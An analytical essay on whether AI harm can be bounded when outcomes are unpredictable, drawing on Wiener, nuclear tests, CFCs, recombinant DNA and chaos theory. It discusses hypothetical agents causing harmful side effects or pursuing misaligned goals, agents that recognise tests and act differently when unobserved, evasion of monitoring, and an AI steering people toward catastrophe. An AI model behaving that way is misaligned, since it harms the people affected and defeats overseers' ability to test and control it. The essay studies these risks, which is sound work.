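# Whether AI systems can be kept from causing unintended harm when outcomes are unpredictable

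## The argument and its terms

Whether people can keep AI systems from causing unintended harm is a central question of AI safety, the field that studies how AI goes wrong and how to prevent it. One pessimistic answer is that nobody can keep a powerful system's harm within a limit, because nobody can foresee everything the system will bring about. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early version of this argument in 1960, when the learning machines he discussed played checkers. More recent writers have restated it for systems that run software, spend money and operate equipment. The outcome they fear most is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The argument also covers much smaller harms, which are easier to think about.

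### A freezer full of vaccines

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. Suppose a hospital puts one in charge of its lighting, heating and power sockets and tells it to cut the electricity bill. The agent ranks the circuits by consumption, finds a storeroom socket that draws power day and night, and switches it off. This lowers the bill, but the socket powers a freezer full of vaccines, which are ruined within a week.

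The lower bill is the intended result. If the hospital's engineer also expected dimmer corridors at night and accepted them, she foresaw that result without intending it. The loss of the vaccines was unforeseen, but more care would have prevented it, because anyone who had compared the storeroom's contents with the list of circuits could have predicted it. A result is unpredictable only if nobody could have predicted it with the knowledge and computing power available. An example would be a generator fault, triggered by the agent's rapid switching, that the manufacturer did not know about and no existing test would have revealed. After an accident, people tend to say that nobody expected it, but this shows only that the result was unforeseen.

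In this report, an unintended end is any result that the designers did not aim at, whether the system pursued it as a goal or caused it as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The ruined vaccines are a side effect, because the agent would have saved just as much electricity if they had somehow survived in a warm freezer. In an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that pursues an unintended end as a goal. The robot is trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. It learns to prefer red floors, though its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, and once it gets hold of red paint it covers the ground with it. Such a robot is misaligned, meaning that it has goals or dispositions that differ from those its designers intended.

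Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction for human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a person to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that it would forbid as a means. The distinction is hard to draw in close cases. Switching off the freezer is the agent's means of saving power, and it is not obvious that letting the contents warm up is a separate event. The distinction hardly affects the size of the harm, since the vaccines are lost either way, but it matters more for the remedy.

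Side effects like those in the freezer example come from what the goal leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The paper's example is a robot that knocks over a vase in its way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but may not be able to list everything else in the room that could break. Amodei and colleagues hoped for methods that would "prevent or at least bound" such harm.

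A result that surprises the designers may be one that the system was already working towards. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system does not know that harm will follow. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The freezer case could be either, depending on whether the agent had the storeroom inventory. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically, and worry more about misalignment, where the system itself is the adversary.

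### Three senses of "stopping"

The hospital could have stopped the loss in three different senses. It could have ruled the loss out by wiring the freezer to a circuit that the agent cannot switch. It could have limited the loss to at most a quarter of the stock by dividing the vaccines equally among four freezers and installing a relay that lets the agent cut power to only one of them. Or it could have interrupted the loss once it had begun, with a temperature alarm and a nurse to restore the power before the vaccines warmed.

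These measures require different knowledge. To wire the freezer separately, the engineer has to think of that freezer, or of a class of equipment that includes it. To use the relay, she has to know that freezers matter, but not which one the agent will pick or why. The alarm doesn't require her to predict the agent's actions, but it does require a sensor in the right place, someone within earshot and enough time to respond.

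A bound is an upper limit on the amount of harm, or on the probability of a given harm, that holds whatever the system does. The relay gives a bound of one quarter of the stock, provided that the agent cannot bypass it. An alarm that fails one time in a hundred gives no bound on probability if the agent can switch it off.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

- **Premise 1.** Nobody can predict in full what a sufficiently capable AI system will bring about.
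- **Premise 2.** People can bound harm in advance only if they can predict what the system will bring about.
- **Premise 3.** Nobody can rely on noticing, and stopping in time, a harm that they did not rule out in advance.
- **Premise 4.** A powerful system can do more harm than any acceptable limit allows.
- **Conclusion.** Nobody can ensure that the harm stays within an acceptable limit.

The argument is valid: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. To ensure that harm stays within a limit, people need a system too weak to exceed it ($W$), or a bound set in advance ($B$), or an interruption they can count on ($I$). Writing $E$ for "somebody can ensure it" and $F$ for "somebody can predict in full", the steps are

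$$E \Rightarrow (W \lor B \lor I), \quad B \Rightarrow F, \quad \neg F, \quad \neg I, \quad \neg W.$$

From $B \Rightarrow F$ and $\neg F$ it follows that there is no bound. Premise 3 removes interruption and Premise 4 removes weakness, so nothing remains on the right of the first arrow, and $E$ is false. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. (Denying that $W$, $B$ and $I$ exhaust the options is not promising, because ruling a result out and limiting its size both count as bounds.)

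The derivation depends on the words "in full". $F$ must mean the same thing in both premises, so Premise 2 must be that bounding harm requires *complete* prediction. If bounding the loss of vaccines requires only one modest prediction, such as that the agent will not bypass the relay, the argument fails even if Premise 1 is true.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold a less demanding version of Premise 2. They describe safety as keeping outcomes inside a target set, and grant that this requires predicting only whether the system's behaviour tends to lead into the set, not every output. Their argument therefore needs a stronger Premise 1, under which even this coarser prediction cannot be made. To support it, they assume that no intelligent system can know for certain, before it deliberates, how its deliberation will end. They infer that no simple procedure can predict whether a system's deliberation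 would lead to harm, because a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself and learn the answer in advance. They admit that the starting assumption rests on intuition.

Premise 2 also fails for weak systems, whatever "predict" means. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its moves can't do serious harm. Premise 4 is meant to exclude such cases. But how much harm a system can do depends on its permissions (the files, accounts, money, machines and people it can affect) as well as its abilities, so Premise 4 is not only about intelligence.

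Each of the other premises has current defenders. For Premise 1, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that the difficulty arises because developers make these systems by fitting billions or trillions of variables to data, and so have no complete blueprint of the internal logic from which to work out behaviour. For Premise 4, Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI exceeding human ability, and they plan for incidents large enough to harm humanity significantly.

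*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) supports Premise 3, stating that people can fully observe loss of control only after it happens, when it may be too late to regain control. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't rule out warning signs. The paper proposes measuring three: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring. Some experts reject the premise outright. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the views that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour, and that AI will never have the capabilities required for a catastrophic loss of control.

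Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the opposing guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and seldom about present facts. In one comparison, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy share the view that extinction must be avoided and describe today's AI in much the same way, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have before, while Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after an existential failure.

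### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Nobody can ensure" is ambiguous. The weak reading is that nobody can be certain the harm will stay within the limit. The strong reading is that nobody can give any useful bound, even a bound on probability.

Suppose the hospital would accept a chance of one in ten thousand per year of losing more than a quarter of its vaccines. Someone might still be able to justify a claim that the risk is that low if the weak conclusion is true, but not if the strong one is. The practical difference is large. People cross bridges even though no engineer can promise with certainty that they will stand. To show that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. A safety case can still succeed if the weak conclusion is true, but no safety case for a powerful system can succeed if the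 strong one is.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) draws only the weak conclusion. He argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals (a claim related to what others call Vinge's principle). He infers that completely safe AI will always be impossible, but that safer AI is still worth pursuing because people can make some predictions about the systems they design. His podcast argument, as Koçak and colleagues describe it, is also about guaranteed safety. It compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. This argument is hard to dispute, but few people who deploy software ask for such a guarantee.

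Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that systems with general, human-like intelligence would be "intrinsically unsafe". They mean that nobody could know beforehand that such a system was safe, so a system that never hurt anybody could still count as unsafe. Yet they concede that their argument about deliberation does not apply to probabilistic predictions. People often predict their own choices with fair confidence, for instance that they will not have ice cream for dinner, and a machine might do the same.

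To close the gap, they add that with stakes this high, a probabilistic method must have provable error margins, and that they know of no reliable way to get them. This objection applies to present methods, and better ones could overcome it. They also cite a theorem in control theory that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it, which would make an adequate controller about as complex as the AI. This may well be true of a controller that has to steer the AI, but it is less convincing for one that only has to keep something below a limit. A fuse, for example, limits the current in a wire without containing a model of the appliance connected to it.

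### Wiener's version

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and is therefore always open to human interference. Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, first gave the paper as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May.

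Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs. A simple program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs clearly outplayed their programmers, with tactics that "may be quite unforeseen". He concluded that their makers do not have "completely effective control" over them.

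Wiener thought a machine's independence, harmless in a game of checkers, became dangerous when combined with speed and with goals the machine carries out literally. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared the owner's position to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The power to intervene is not enough in such a case, because people who lack timely information about a machine may not know when to turn it off, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it.

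Wiener held Premise 3, at least for machines that perform beyond human understanding, and he thought that understanding ought to keep up with a machine's performance. He held Premise 4 for one application, a learning machine that controlled the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to train on war games, and if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points by sacrificing the country's survival.

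He was more careful about Premise 1 than some of his successors. He allowed that people may in principle be able to comprehend any machine they can build "sooner or later", but objected that later might be too late. In the terms used here, he claimed that many results would be unforeseen when it mattered, not that they would always be unpredictable. He also didn't think disaster was inevitable. When asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he answered that the danger was there "if we don't take a realistic attitude".

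Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). It has no will, and its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but the bottle factory can cause harm without a will, because it does exactly what its owner specified and a rule can have consequences that surprise the person who wrote it. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". But he also observed that the automatic factory had still not fully arrived and that computers had mostly been used to store and process information, so those years had hardly tested the fears.

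Wiener left Premise 2 open. He advised that if a machine is too fast to interrupt, we should be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one "which we really desire". This suggests that the right purpose might keep people safe even if no one can predict the machine's every action, but he gave no method for checking a purpose. He also did not consider limiting the size of the loss. If the bottle factory had stopped whenever its warehouse was full, the owner could have lost no more than one warehouse of bottles, however little he understood the machines.

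## Earlier technologies whose harms were or were not bounded

The four premises mention AI, but the same argument would apply to any powerful new technology. If nobody can foresee everything a technology will do, and harm can't be bounded without that foresight, then people should have failed to bound the harm from earlier technologies too. Some of those technologies are old enough for us to check whether that happened.

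The sociologist Robert Merton gave a general reason to accept something like Premise 1 in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), which lists five reasons why people's actions so often have results they did not expect. The most obvious is ignorance, since the necessary knowledge may not exist or may take too long to acquire before a decision is due. The second is error in judging the present situation, inferring what will follow, choosing an action or carrying it out. Merton blamed many errors on habit, because people assume that an action which worked before will work again. The third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", his term for wanting the intended result so much that one considers no other. The fourth is basic values, which can have the same effect when people feel they must act whatever follows. The fifth is that a public prediction may change people's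 behaviour and so falsify itself. Merton remarked that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

Most of these causes make results unforeseen without making them unpredictable. Someone too eager or too dutiful to consider the consequences could have done so, and a colleague can catch an error. Only ignorance that no effort would have cured directly supports Premise 1. Merton's five causes also don't determine how large the consequences can get, so an engineer could accept them all and still think that the damage from a particular machine has an upper limit.

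### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists looked for a limit to the harm an atomic bomb could do while they were designing it. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that a fission bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). The bomb would heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei fused with each other or with hydrogen from water vapour. The energy released would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, said forty years later that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In public, though, Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" and said it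 needed detailed examination.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation for Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1946. This was a year after the first test, which therefore went ahead on earlier work. They compared two rates. Fusion heats the nuclei, the nuclei pass energy to the electrons, and the electrons radiate it away as light, which escapes because air is transparent. If $G(T)$ is the rate at which air at temperature $T$ gains energy from fusion and $L(T)$ is the rate at which it loses energy to radiation, the reaction can spread only if $G$ is at least as large as $L$ at some temperature. They found that

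$$L(T) > G(T) \quad \text{for every } T.$$

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch, which gives a target area of about 2 barns (the barn is the unit nuclear physicists use for such areas). Experiments with neutrons striking nitrogen had found about an eighth of a barn, even at the energies where reactions were most likely. The physicists also assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy they gave for reactions that emit an alpha particle (a helium nucleus).

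This is a bound in the sense defined earlier, and it did not require anyone to predict what the bomb would do. The physicists could not predict its power. Guesses in their betting pool before the first test ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. So Premise 2 is false as a general claim about technology. The bound did, however, require a well-tested theory of how hot electrons radiate and a ceiling on how often nuclei can react.

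Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called it disquieting that the ratio of energy losses to gains shrank as the temperature rose. They wrote in the abstract, which Inside Science quotes in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that reaching the worrying temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and that a further kind of energy loss would then stop the reaction. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they asked for more work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. Their bound applied only to the reaction's spread, and they noted that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through earth shock and radioactive contamination.

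### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, while the best forecast had been 6, with an estimated range of 4 to 8 according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

The usual explanation is that Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel, a lithium compound. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers treated the remaining lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons split it too, which made more tritium and a much bigger explosion. The details of the miscalculation are still secret, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand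 and Sandberg (2008) class this as a failure of the model and not of the theory, because the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction. In 1946, by contrast, Konopinski and his co-authors had assumed the worst about a reaction they knew too little about.

The yield error probably did not cause most of the harm, though it is the best-known part of the story. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which they considered unlikely but wanted safety planning to allow for. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so they had some interest in defending the testers. Still, a dated message is better evidence than the lower maximum that other accounts repeat. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough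 away for an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the blast.

The fallout forecast failed because the planners misjudged the source of the fallout. They expected debris that reached the stratosphere to stay there until most of its radioactivity had decayed, so they calculated the fallout from a column 15 miles wide. The real source was a cloud about 100 miles wide, and heavy particles dropped out of it quickly. As safety margins, the planners had counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included smaller particles than before, and widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These margins allowed for wrong numbers within the model but not for a source nearly seven times as wide as it assumed.

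The planners had little evidence that the debris would stay up. After a 10-megaton test in 1952, investigators could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris, and some officers assumed the rest was safely in the stratosphere. This looks like the habit Merton described. The commanders did not fully trust the theory and still required winds that would carry the cloud away from inhabited islands, but they thought anything falling from such a height would arrive too late and too thinly spread to be dangerous. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the forecast yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes.

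By their count, about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The National Security Archive reports that the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, but took two days to reach the people of Rongelap and Utirik. The fallout also hit the 23 crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated. An article in the National Security Archive's collection says the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from all the American tests might account for 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

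The task force could have limited the harm without a correct model of the cloud. Firing the bomb from a barge would have reduced the local fallout, and the task force used barges for four of the six Castle tests. It put Bravo on land because the instruments needed solid ground, which is a fair example of Merton's immediacy of interest. It could also have evacuated the nearest atolls beforehand, as the Navy had done for much smaller tests in 1946, although that would not have helped the fishermen.

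### CFCs and recombinant DNA

People had at least thought of the harm in both nuclear cases, but nobody had thought of the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would do when Thomas Midgley and his colleagues introduced them as refrigerants around 1930. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs react with hardly anything, so they did not burn and were safe to breathe in small amounts. Their low reactivity also lets them last for decades, long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Because the process does not use up the chlorine, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

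In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone, and they expected the ozone layer to thin slowly across the world. In 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported a much more abrupt loss, with springtime ozone over their station down by about a third. Reactions on the particles of polar clouds, which the models had left out, were speeding up the loss. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it to phase out CFCs. According to a United Nations assessment published in 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

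This counts against Premise 3, since people noticed a harm that nobody had ruled out and then reduced it. Whether they stopped it "in time" depends on how one regards more than a century of damage and repair. They also had advantages they could not have counted on. The loss built up over years, the Antarctic station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, and the chemicals were made by a small number of companies that could develop substitutes. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out another piece of luck in his Nobel lecture. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and he thought that if industry had chosen bromine compounds, the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

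Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research before they had evidence of harm. By the early 1970s they could splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated danger. They were acting at the early stage described by the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control but people don't yet know what needs controlling.

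The containment was partly physical, such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, and partly biological. For riskier experiments, researchers were to use bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A weakened strain limits the spread of any gene put into it, so the biologists did not have to know what each gene would do, as long as they were right that the strain could not survive outside. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the danger came to look smaller.

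Asilomar is weak evidence that containment works against something dangerous, because most of the organisms being contained would probably have done no harm if they had escaped. Containment of pathogens known to be deadly has failed. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died.

The more successful limits in these cases did not depend on guessing which conditions would arise. The ignition calculation covered every temperature, and the use of weakened bacteria covered every inserted gene. The fallout plot for Bravo depended on one account of where the debris would go. Nothing limited the harm that mattered from CFCs, because the chemists had checked for fire and poison and had no reason to check for anything else.

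### When the safety argument may itself be wrong

Even a bound that covers every case rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues offer a way to allow for this. Let $f$ be the probability that the safety argument is flawed, $r$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $h$ the risk if it is flawed. A report which puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only $r$, the probability of catastrophe *if* its reasoning is right. The probability that people actually care about, $p$, is

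$$p = (1 - f)\,r + f\,h.$$

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

$$p = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-5},$$

or about 1 in 100,000. This is ten thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. (Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both unknowns, which gives just over one in a million.) A more careful calculation within the same argument would hardly change the answer.

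A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals, and most flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and estimates are often little better than guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, reasonably replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that an unavoidable decision has to rest on rough expert judgement.

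Bounds can still be useful under this formula. The hospital in the freezer example would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, so a corrected figure of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy it. A second argument that fails independently of the first helps a great deal. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk when both fail is still 1 in 100, the second term falls to 1 in 100 million. Physicists used a similar approach when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that such a black hole would evaporate at once. They also argued that, if it didn't, cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes, which would have destroyed dense stars that still exist. Ord and colleagues thought this was much better than a single argument but still not enough. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a limit of 1,000 expected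 deaths, the second term would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million.

The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, shows that a careful argument can contain an unnoticed flaw. It used about 30 steps of reasoning to estimate the risk of one kind of disaster at below two in a billion per year. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived cosmic-ray collisions far more violent than any in the machine. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that any observer would find that their own planet had survived, even in a universe where such collisions often destroy planets. Correcting the argument lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion per year.

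The same effect distorts any attempt to judge new technologies by past ones. Nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone, so a clean record up to now is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Fame distorts the record in the other direction, because people remember Bravo and the ozone hole, while hardly anyone writes about a pressure valve that worked. A handful of well-known cases therefore can't show how often bounds hold, but a single case in which a bound held without complete prediction is enough to refute the premise that this never happens.

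For AI, the formula matters most when a developer claims that the risk is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If someone already puts the risk at 10 per cent, allowing for a slight chance that their reasoning is flawed barely changes the estimate.

### Where AI differs

An AI agent searches for ways to reach its goal, unlike bombs, gases and bacteria. The mistake about lithium-7 mattered because the bomb happened to contain a lot of it. A mistake in an agent's safeguards may open a shortcut to its goal, which a capable agent is likely to find. In the formula, this raises the probability of harm given a flaw. If that probability rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 in the example above, the total becomes about 1 in 2,000, which the hospital would reject.

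AI systems are also easy to copy. Suppose that the original figures apply to each run of an agent, and that a company runs it a million times. If the safety argument is sound, the runs together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed adds about the same again, because a 1 in 100 chance of harm per run makes harm practically certain over a million runs. The total is about 1 in 500. Every copy relies on the same argument, which is either sound for all of them or flawed for all of them, so the 1 in 100,000 risk for a single run can't simply be multiplied by a million. Copying also lets a developer run the same system thousands of times with little at stake before trusting it with more, which was not possible with CFCs because there is only one ozone layer.

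An AI system can respond to its safeguards, and this difference from earlier technologies favours the pessimists most. Lithium-7 reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, so a good enough experiment before 1954 would have corrected the forecast. An agent may be able to read a description of the rules meant to contain it, or recognise a test and behave differently. Merton thought that only people, and not things like Halley's comet, could make a prediction fail by learning of it, but an agent is more like a person in this respect. An experiment on an agent is therefore good evidence about its later conduct only if the agent behaves much the same when it believes nobody is testing it.

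## Kinds of unpredictability, and what each leaves predictable

Premise 1 is that nobody can fully predict what a sufficiently capable AI system will bring about. This could be true for several reasons. Small causes may grow too fast to track, as they do in the weather. Running a computation may be the only way to learn what it does. The system may be better at its task than the person trying to predict it, or it may be able to recognise a test. Some of its mistakes may be random. In each case something stays predictable, and that may be enough to limit the harm.

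### Chaos

A process is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how fast this happens in a simplified pinball machine, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks arranged in a triangle. The disks have radius $R$, and any two of them are at least a distance $L$ apart. Suppose the player's aim is uncertain by a tiny sideways distance $u_0$. If the ball strikes the first disk at an angle $\theta$ from head-on, the point of impact is uncertain by a small angle $\delta$, where $u_0 = R\cos\theta\,\delta$. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has travelled to the next disk, its position is uncertain by

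$$u_1 \ge 2L\,\delta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,u_0 \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,u_0 .$$

With $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, then after 12 bounces it is

$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10}\ \text{m} \approx 2.4\ \text{cm}.$$

This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that ought to hit a disk in the middle may miss it altogether.

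More intelligence would help very little. A player who can aim to a hundredth of a millimetre can predict the ball's path for only about five bounces. Improving the aim a hundred-thousandfold, to the width of an atom, adds only seven more. Quantum mechanics limits further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

But the ball never leaves the table, because a real table has walls and a glass cover. In the frictionless version, it also never moves faster than it did at launch. Someone protecting a nearby window needs to know how strong the glass cover is, but not the ball's path. If Premise 1 means only that some details can't be predicted, it is true of pinball machines and gives no special reason to fear AI.

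Averages often remain predictable in chaotic systems as well. Nobody can forecast the weather much more than ten days ahead, according to *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) by the research group AI Impacts, but historical records still support statistical predictions. For example, nobody knows whether it will rain in Rome on a particular day next July, but it is safe to say that it won't snow. Such predictions work only while the statistics are stable, and AI Impacts warns that the statistics of something like a brain might also change chaotically.

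Heninger drew the stronger conclusion that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. He discusses an apparent counterexample, professional pinball players. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. A reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk, argues that fast control can make up for poor prediction. Fusion reactors, for instance, hold a chaotic plasma in place with fairly simple control systems that react before the plasma has moved far.

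I think the reply is right about control, but control requires a controller that reacts faster than the errors grow. This is easy to arrange for a plasma, but harder when a person supervises an agent that acts hundreds of times a minute. Wiener had the same worry about machines too fast to interrupt.

Chaos also limits what an AI system can plan. AI Impacts considers a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because some link would depend on something chaotic. People may be chaotic too. Chaos in networks of neurons typically makes them unpredictable within a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original, and an AI could not reliably use the copy to rehearse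 manipulating that person.

This is only limited comfort. AI Impacts offers the page as a starting point for discussion and acknowledges that much human behaviour is predictable. Confidence tricksters don't need to simulate their victim's neurons. They watch how the victim responds and adjust, much as the pinball professional does. An AI could steer people in the same way, even though chaos rules out long plans that depend on one exact sequence of events.

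### Computations without a shortcut

A chaotic process is hard to predict because nobody knows its starting point exactly. Some processes are hard to predict even when the starting point and the rules are known. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, called a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to carry out all of them.

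Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random.

Prediction may still be possible for someone who asks for less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to replace each of the 256 rules with a coarser one. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that the blocks obeyed. If $f_A$ is one step of the original rule, $f_B$ one step of the coarse rule, $C$ the operation that turns cells into blocks and $T$ the number of original steps per coarse step, the requirement is

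$$C\left(f_A^{\,T t}\, a\right) = f_B^{\,t}\, C(a) \quad \text{for every starting row } a \text{ and every } t.$$

Running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring the starting state and then running the coarse system.

Rule 146 looks random, but some of its large-scale behaviour is easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, updating once every three steps of the original rule. Under rule 128, a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so a run of ones loses a block at each end with every update. We can therefore predict, without simulating the individual cells, that a run of ten blocks, or 30 cells, will vanish after five updates, which is 15 steps of the original rule.

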